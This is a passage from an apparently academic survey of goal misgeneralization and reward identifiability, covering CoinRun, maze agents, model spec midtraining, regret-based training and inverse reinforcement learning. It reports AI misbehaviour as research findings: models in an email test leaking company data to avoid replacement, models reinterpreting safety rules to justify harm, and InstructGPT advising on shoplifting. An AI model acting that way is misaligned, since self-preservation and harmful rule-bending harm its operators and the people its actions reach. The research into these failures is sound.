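To call a failure goal misgeneralization, one has to show that the agent is pursuing something and not merely repeating a routine. Langosco and colleagues adapted a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of situations and moves. An "agent" chooses moves that serve some reward function R. A "device" follows a fixed rule d that maps its immediate input to a move. Each kind of explanation gets a probability averaged over all its versions:

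p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight that the observer gives to each version beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, then

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Goal misgeneralization occurs, on this definition, when the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. Their agents had one of the balloons as a goal and took a best move with probability 1 − ε, with ε averaged over its range. Their devices responded only to the cell in front and the last move, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. The method classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, and also one that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It classified a triangle that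 ran in circles as a device, and also one that turned whenever it met a wall. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

Langosco and colleagues validated their definition on four kinds of scripted path in a grid 20 squares wide. In the table's second and third columns, smaller numbers mean better explanations.

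| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new start, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the third path, a capability failure, from the other three. It does not by itself separate the second path from the fourth, since both are plainly goal-directed. For that, the observer also needs the reward, or the probabilities of the individual goals:

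η(R | τ) / η(R′ | τ) = [p(τ | R) / p(τ | R′)] × [η(R) / η(R′)].

If R and R′ are coextensive, the same moves are best under both in every situation along the path. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the observer's odds don't change. In the first row of the table, for example, the odds between "go to the goal object" and "go to this square" stay the same however many such paths the observer records. The test can therefore show that an agent has a goal without showing which one, and only a distinguishing case can change the odds.

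The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals that Orseau and colleagues' agents could have, though they remark that one might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls". They acknowledge that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more generally that behavioural measures depend on how their designers have formalized goals and agents, and assume that someone can list the possible goals.

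Langosco and colleagues did not apply the test to the CoinRun agents. They acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments. It therefore remains unclear whether the agents pursue a goal or are devices, because a short rule for moving right explains some of what they do. Avoiding enemies on unfamiliar levels requires more than that rule, but a sufficiently elaborate device could also do it.

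### A broader definition and further cases

Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization in a way that applies to any learning system. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The system is capable of a task if a little further tuning would enable it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

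The capability requirement is stricter than anything in Langosco and colleagues' definition, and it makes CoinRun a less certain example. If the network barely encodes the coin, as Trinh and colleagues think, it might need more than a little tuning to collect coins. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead asks whether the agent would act differently if it were sure to get the coin anyway, and concludes that the agent never intended to get it.

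Shah and colleagues illustrate their definition with a flight-booking assistant that learns from Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes stops most, then night flights, then cost, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. In both of her recorded choices, she took the only non-stop flight. A different set of weights, −5 for stops, +2 for night flights and +1 for cost, predicts the same choices. An assistant that learned this second set would book her an expensive night flight over a cheap daytime one whenever both were non-stop.

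Their Monster Gridworld creates a similar ambiguity through the length of its training rounds. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. Agents trained on rounds of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them, so shields stayed valuable. In test rounds of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favouring shields over apples. Agents trained on rounds of 100 steps switched to apples. The 25-step rounds contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, since apples earned points and shields never did, but putting shields first lowered the score too little for training to correct it.

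In another grid, an agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The grid held at most ten trees. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 0.29 with nine standing, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The agent kept learning throughout. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues count "chop as fast as possible" as a misgeneralized goal, because more chopping had always been better while the agent was unskilled. Another interpretation is that the agent had the right goal but had not yet learned how trees grow back.

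A more striking case involved an agent built by other researchers, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. During training, an expert partner often showed the way. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent still navigated skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included the mounting penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. "Follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" had been coextensive whenever the expert was present, and the test with the wrong-way partner distinguished them.

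Gopher, a language model, showed something similar without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown letters, in which a computer asked for the value of each letter and then gave the answer. Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" All ten examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question before answering".

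Such cases show that this kind of failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that the examples conclusively establish only a pattern in behaviour, which is often hard to distinguish from a failure of capability. It also acknowledges that the pattern may be all that matters in practice if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal.

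Outside games, it can also be unclear what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It might have learned to "give an informative answer" from harmless questions, where doing so fits the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice to a refusal. In that case, the model was doing what training had rewarded, and the ratings were at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

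## What decides which of several fitting targets training instils?

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents learned to move right instead of pursuing the coin. The reward cannot explain why, since both earned the same reward on the training levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma proving the general point that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

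By Section 3's formula, when two targets make the same moves best, the data leave an observer's odds between them unchanged, so whichever was favoured beforehand stays favoured. This suggests that the target training instils may also depend on what favoured it beforehand. In a trained program, this could be a bias in how it learns, such as a neural network's tendency to pick up some features of an image faster than others, or a preference left over from earlier training. If the targets are only approximately coextensive, a few distinguishing cases in the training data may be enough to favour one.

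### Which features a maze agent follows

Jason Brown and Edward Young examined the effects of bias and training history in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in random mazes eight squares wide, each containing one of 12 objects (a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue). Reaching the object earned 1 point and ended the round, and every other step subtracted 0.1. An agent that learned to reach a red cross could equally well be pursuing red things, crosses or any object.

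Twelve agents each trained on one object for 3 million steps. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

Each test maze contained two objects. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which form 276 pairs, and each agent ran 100 times on every pair. For an agent trained on red crosses, a maze with a red diamond and a blue cross is a distinguishing case.

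Nothing in training determined what an agent should do when it saw two objects, so it might have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, like the Elo rating of a chess player, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Such scores can fit only if preferences are consistent: an agent that usually picks A over B and B over C must also usually pick A over C. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This is an average over nearly 300 agents, because it includes others that trained with a worthless second object in the maze.)

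Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, which agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. In section 3, agents that had learned to find a yellow line or gem also seemed to follow colour. A general rule such as "networks prefer shape" therefore doesn't reliably predict what a particular agent will pursue.

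### What earlier training leaves behind

Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained first to reach a blue diamond and then to reach a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, even after 3 million steps without reward for either.

When the two goals had a feature in common, the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross developed a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red things collects the new reward from the start, so training has little to correct. Brown and Young saw no drop in performance for some of these agents when the goal changed. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned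 that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Brown and Young built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters. The model describes each agent with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and works in five steps:

1. Give each object a value v = φ · Sw. Here φ lists which of the ten features the object has, and w holds the ten numbers. The matrix S sets how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others.
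2. Turn values into choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. Simulate training by changing w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term with weight τ allows for imperfect agents, and makes the changes stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
4. If there is a second stage, repeat step 3 with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
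5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, adjust S, τ and the starting value of w, and run the simulation again. These 57 settings are the same for all agents.

If the maze contains only the goal and the simulation runs until w stops changing, then

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ,

where φ describes the goal and v_old is its value before this stage. The term 1/τ − v_old is the goal's shortfall. Training divides this shortfall among the goal's features and stops when it is gone.

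An invented example shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose that all features gain value equally easily and without spillover, that their values start at zero, and that 1/τ = 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

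A red cross already has a value of 1 after training on the red diamond, because it is red. The second stage therefore adds only 1 more, half to red and half to cross. It doesn't change the diamond's value.

With Brown and Young's fitted settings, features gain value at different rates. Training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to crosses as to red, while training on a red diamond adds about a quarter more value to red than to diamonds. This matches the difference between the two agents described earlier.

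Brown and Young tested the model on training histories it had not been fitted to, using an error measure that is zero for perfect predictions. The model's error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.207 for a version that used only the last goal. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices left an error of 0.092. On the data used for fitting, the model picked the agent's favourite in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% if one ignores how often the agent reached neither object. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for chance.

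A version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well as the full model (0.155), so order probably matters less overall than the table suggests. The experiments used only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories make up for the single seeds. Similar histories help with averages, but they cannot show how much two agents with the same history would differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found large differences between agents that differed only in their seed.

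### Documents that supply a reason

A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before it begins a new training task, so it has a far longer training history than a maze agent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately added to that history to settle which of several fitting targets later training would instil. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Midtraining here means training on invented documents that discuss the spec, after the model has learned to predict general text but before it trains on examples of the desired behaviour.

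In their main demonstration, Li and colleagues used chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value. The researchers wrote two specs, one for each wider value, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open language model, on documents about each spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

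The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas the cheese chats had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the America documents expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed the intended value less strongly, so the cheese chats also had an effect.

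The documents left the cheese chats as ambiguous as before. Their effect resembles changing the prior weights in section 3's formula. The method works only if developers know which reason they intend and can explain it. The demonstration also used only one small model and measured the preferences and opinions it expressed, not what it would do as an agent.

A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, did test agents. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about this spec and then on conversations with one question and one answer. In the test, each model handled a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7%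 for Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14% respectively.

The advantage can disappear with enough examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, using one seed. At the upper end, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents if the conversations included reasoning. Both versions then had rates close to zero, so only a harder test could show whether a difference remained.

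They also compared ways of writing a spec. Starting from five bare rules, they added either the reasons for each rule or a larger number of detailed subrules, and both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons worked better than subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. We would expect this if a bare rule fits several purposes and stating the reason excludes some of them.

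Researchers at Google DeepMind tried midtraining on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. It helped on most of their four safety tests, but only after many weeks without any benefit, and it often damaged the model's abilities. Their early midtrained models could list the intended traits when asked about good principles, but did not reliably show them in conversation. A test that only asks a model to name its values could therefore mislead us about what it pursues.

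The same researchers accidentally created a new ambiguity. They wanted the model to judge when to act and when to check with the user, so they wrote examples in which it asked the user to clarify an unclear request. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every example fitted both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask", much as Gopher's examples in section 3 fitted two rules.

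In response, the researchers had a language model scan batches of training examples for recurring patterns and count how common each one was. This is a way to look for rival targets in the data before training, which takes less effort than looking for them in behaviour afterwards. However, filtering out examples that opened by validating the user's emotions reduced the share of the trained model's answers that opened this way only from 26% to 20%.

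### Predicting which other values will change

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) later tried to predict how training on one value would affect others. They took 66 values from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, and trained copies of four open language models on one value at a time. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions, so each scenario was in effect a distinguishing case for that pair.

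If a is how often the original model acted in line with some other value, and a′ is how often the trained copy did, the effect of training is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the rate rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

A result of 0.5 means training on one value closed half the remaining gap for the other, while −1 means the trained copy never acted on the other value.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects without looking at the trained copies. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the base model's internal activations when responses supported or opposed each value did much better, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because training on value A can affect value B more than the reverse, whereas similarity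 is the same in both directions.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a higher correlation, 0.741, for predicting how a model's values would change during one stage of its training. They used only the dataset for that stage and the model's activations on it. Their figure is not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' because they predicted the effects of one real dataset rather than those of many separate experiments.

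### Rare distinguishing cases

Developers can also reduce the ambiguity itself by including distinguishing cases in the training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how many are enough. They call the change described in section 1, where the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in later use, a proxy-distinguishing shift. In their theorems, a level counts as distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

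Write V(π; Λ) for policy π's average return for the true goal over a distribution Λ of levels, scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at any policy within ε of the best. Their first theorem concerns standard training, which maximizes average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that training could accept, because

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_train) − ε,

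and which is nevertheless optimal for the proxy in later use and does badly on the true goal:

V(π; Λ_use) < max V(π′; Λ_use) − βC.

The theorem holds because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α = 0.001, training that stops within 0.01 of the best score could end with an agent that follows this policy. The theorem shows only that standard training permits such an agent, and whether training produces one depends on biases and history like those described above.

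The second theorem concerns regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return on a given level θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret over all levels is as small as possible. Any policy within ε of that minimum satisfies

V(π; Λ_use) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_use) − ε,

whatever mixture of the levels it later meets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε on every single level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Rarity no longer matters, because one level with a misplaced coin counts as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

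This is like a game in which an adversary picks levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps moving the coin until the agent goes after it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a related guarantee that, under certain conditions on the reward, the agent can solve every solvable level if this game reaches equilibrium. Choosing the levels with the lowest return would work less well, because the adversary could pick unsolvable levels, where every policy does equally badly and the agent learns nothing about its goal.

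### Regret-based training in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard and regret-based training in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels but 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Some further runs used only ordinary levels, and others used only distinguishing ones.

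Under standard training, which drew levels at random, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found a clear improvement in CoinRun with 2%, so the necessary share depends on the task.

The regret-based methods kept a store of levels and prioritised those with high estimated regret. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced, ACCEL, also made small random edits to stored levels. With the exact regret, it worked well in all three worlds even when only one original level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits,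 ACCEL could prevent the failure even if none of the original levels were distinguishing.

Exact regret could be computed only because these mazes were simple enough for an algorithm to solve. As *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out, computing it requires the optimal policy, so in complex environments developers have to use estimates. One of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' estimates was the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current average score there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are only three chests, so its highest score stayed low and its estimated regret was small. ACCEL therefore gave too little priority to the levels that would have corrected the agent.

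Unlike the perturbation tests in section 2, minimax regret training does not require anyone to guess the proxy goal. But it assumes that developers can train the agent on distinguishing levels, in a simulator or otherwise, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Both assumptions are strong, and the second may fail in unusual situations that the designers of the reward never considered. If the raters in section 3 really preferred advice on stealing to a refusal, showing the model more requests for such advice would only have strengthened the unwanted goal. Section 9 covers the possibility that a model learns to seek the evaluator's approval itself.

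### Extracting the candidates from ambiguous data

The CoinRun method of Armstrong and colleagues, described in section 3, needs to observe distinguishing levels but does not need any reward on them. It formed its two hypotheses by comparing images from the first 50 steps of each new level with situations that had or had not earned a reward in training. After a person chose between the hypotheses, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the reward.

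Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders cannot check how it arrives at the two hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues say that it uses diversification, and describe a published method of this type, DivDis. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, which must all fit the labelled examples but are penalised for giving related answers on new, unlabelled ones. On ordinary CoinRun levels, "coin" and "right-hand end" would both fit. On levels with a misplaced coin, the penalty would favour a pair of outputs whose answers differed.

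The two agents behaved visibly differently. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the new agent turned back to collect the coin. In another, the standard agent got stuck on the left in front of monsters, while the new agent went straight to a coin beside them. The new agent still missed many coins. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how an agent rewarded for collecting the misplaced coins would have done, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to a lack of skill.

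Minimax regret training needs the reward to be correct in rare cases, but it doesn't need a list of candidate goals. Candidate extraction replaces the reward with a person's choice among candidates, which helps only if one of them is the intended goal. Two candidates were enough for CoinRun, where the experimenters already knew which two to expect. In a less familiar task, the intended goal might be a third possibility, or the person might choose an image for a reason that the corresponding candidate goal does not capture.

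## How much of a goal can be recovered from behaviour in chosen environments?

The methods in section 4 compare a few candidate goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, instead starts with every reward function that a given set of situations allows and uses behaviour to rule some out. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to supply reward functions for building agents that succeed at a task.

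Ng and Russell worked out which rewards fit an agent that behaves optimally. As Amin and Singh restate the result, policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state (a situation the agent can be in). P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a. The expected return from each state is (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The inequality therefore requires that the agent never gain by departing from its policy for one step.

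A constant reward makes the left-hand side zero, so it fits any policy, as shown in section 1. Many other rewards usually fit as well, so Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among them. It favours rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The rule selects a single reward, but its selection is not evidence that the agent has that reward.

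### What one environment leaves open

An optimal agent's choices show which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more, if its errors follow a known pattern. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximizes its expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of their unpredictability. Its policy is

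π(a|s) = exp{[Q(s,a) − V(s)] / λ}, where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. V(s) is the total the agent can expect from s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the total if it starts with a. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

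Suppose the observer knows λ and γ and has watched long enough to estimate the policy and the transition probabilities. Then V is the only unknown on the right-hand side of the formula. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not constrain V. For any choice of a number for each state, the formula gives exactly one reward function that has those numbers as its state values and the observed policy as its best policy.

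A grid with 100 squares and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each square add up to 1. The missing 100 are the values of V. This agent's behaviour still reveals more about the reward than the optimal agent's does, because a constant reward no longer fits every policy, only the one that chooses all four actions equally often.

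The remaining freedom includes changes called potential shaping, which alter the reward but not the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 gets an extra reward of 9 for entering a certain square, a penalty of 10 for leaving it, and a penalty of 1 for each step it waits there. If the agent leaves at the next step, the penalty of 10 is worth 9 at the time of entry and cancels the reward. If it waits first, the discounted penalties still total 9. The agent therefore behaves exactly as before, but an observer who inferred the new reward might conclude that the square attracts it.

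More data from the same environment doesn't help recover the goal, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. Behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in cases that never occur, a result that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends from finite sets of states to much more general ones.

Assumptions can rule out some of the rewards that fit the behaviour. If the reward depends only on the agent's current state, the payment of 9 is impossible, because it rewards one of the moves available from a neighbouring square and not the others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward has a simple structure, for example that most of its entries are zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalization,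 which is a convention for picking one of the rewards that fit. This makes estimation possible but doesn't make the chosen reward more likely to be the agent's own.

### Adding a second environment or discount rate

The payment and charge in the example cancel at only one discount rate. For an agent with γ = 0.5, a charge of 10 one step later is discounted to 5 on entry. Entering the square then gives a net reward of 4, so the agent will take a detour to enter it.

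A change in the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the floor becomes slippery, so that a step into the square fails half the time. If the agent receives the reward of 9 for attempting the step, it will often get it without the penalty, so it will keep trying.

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. If two agents have the same reward but different environments or discount rates, the formula above gives two expressions for that reward, which must be equal:

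λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

In the 100-square grid, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply a way to check whether two environments do differ enough. Let n be the number of states, and let T¹_a and T²_a be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the block

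[ I − γ₁T¹_a   I − γ₂T²_a ],

and stack the blocks for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations. There are 2n unknowns, and the added constant always remains free.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on simulated agents in a grid with 100 squares. Each move had a 40% chance of being replaced by a step to a random neighbouring square in one environment, and a 20% chance in the other. The matrix had the required rank, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. The recovered reward also matched to this degree when only the discount rate differed. With real data, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter condition that allows for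 such errors.

Some rewards can't be recovered however many environments the observer uses. If an agent can't influence the weather, a liking for sunshine has no effect on its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. They illustrate this with a grid in which a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. After they observed agents under four wind patterns, further patterns gave no new information about the reward.

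But any reward that fitted those four agents still produced the right behaviour under new wind patterns. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when watching an agent in the new environment would not narrow the reward any further. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similarly modest aim for games with several players. Exact recovery from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible in these games, so the aim is to find rewards that preserve how the players respond to each other.

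### When the observer designs the environments

The results so far concern environments that the observer happens to have. Amin and Singh ask how quickly an experimenter could find an optimal agent's reward if they could choose where every action leads. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Put the states in pairs. In each state, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. Pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
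2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Raise α if the agent gambles and lower it if the agent stays. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale where the worst state has 0 and the best has 1.

Each experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 100 states, finding the best state takes seven experiments, finding the worst takes another seven, and locating the rest to within 0.01 takes about seven more. With 1,000 states, the total rises from about 21 to about 27.

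Few experimenters have such control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square is worth 10 points, five are worth 1 and the rest nothing. When they observed the agent in a single maze, even their best method misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. They recommend choosing each new maze to maximise the guaranteed reduction in the set of rewards that still fit the behaviour. This approach rules out nearly as many rewards as the best possible strategy, while needing more experiments by at most a logarithmic factor.

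The same reasoning applies to the coin and the end of a CoinRun level. Suppose an agent values the coin at w and the end of the level at 1 − w, the episode ends at the first one it reaches, and γ = 0.9. In the training levels it reaches both together, so any w from 0 to 1 fits. Now place the agent between the two, with the end m steps away and the coin m + k steps away. The coin is worth w × 0.9^(m+k) and the end is worth (1 − w) × 0.9^m. The agent takes the coin if

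w × 0.9^k > 1 − w, or equivalently w > 1 / (1 + 0.9^k).

| Extra steps to the coin (k) | The agent takes the coin if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.741 |

If the agent takes the coin when it is up to 4 steps farther away than the end, but not when it is 5 steps farther, w lies between about 0.60 and 0.63. One choice at 4 steps and one at 5 are enough to establish this range, and repeating them would not narrow it.

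Distances come in whole steps, so measuring w more finely requires a gamble like Amin and Singh's. In this test, the coin and the end are equally far away, and there is a trapdoor on the way to the coin. The agent reaches the coin with probability p and otherwise falls through, which ends the episode with no reward. The agent goes for the coin if pw > 1 − w. If it still does so at p = 0.62, w must be above 0.617.

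The gamble also removes the need to assume a value for the discount rate γ. With γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the same choices at 4 and 5 extra steps would put w between 0.71 and 0.75, so an observer who doesn't know γ can't infer w from distances alone. When both targets are equally far away, γ cancels out. The observer can therefore measure w with gambles and then use distances to measure γ.

All this holds only if the agent values nothing except the coin and the end, and chooses optimally between them.

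### Which differences no data can reveal

Observers can also learn about rewards from other sources, such as a person's judgements about which of two runs is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues identify the changes to a reward that cannot be detected from each kind of data, even with unlimited amounts of it. Their rewards can depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. In the table, "noisy" means that errors follow a known pattern in which worse mistakes are rarer.

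| Data from one environment | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a noisy agent | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Recorded runs of a noisy agent | The same, and any change to moves that the agent could never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and any change to unreachable moves |
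| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Any change to impossible moves |

Comparing fragments is informative because a fragment can be a single move, which the judge can compare with doing nothing. A judge who sometimes makes mistakes would reveal more than one who never does, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one fragment is than another, as well as which is better.

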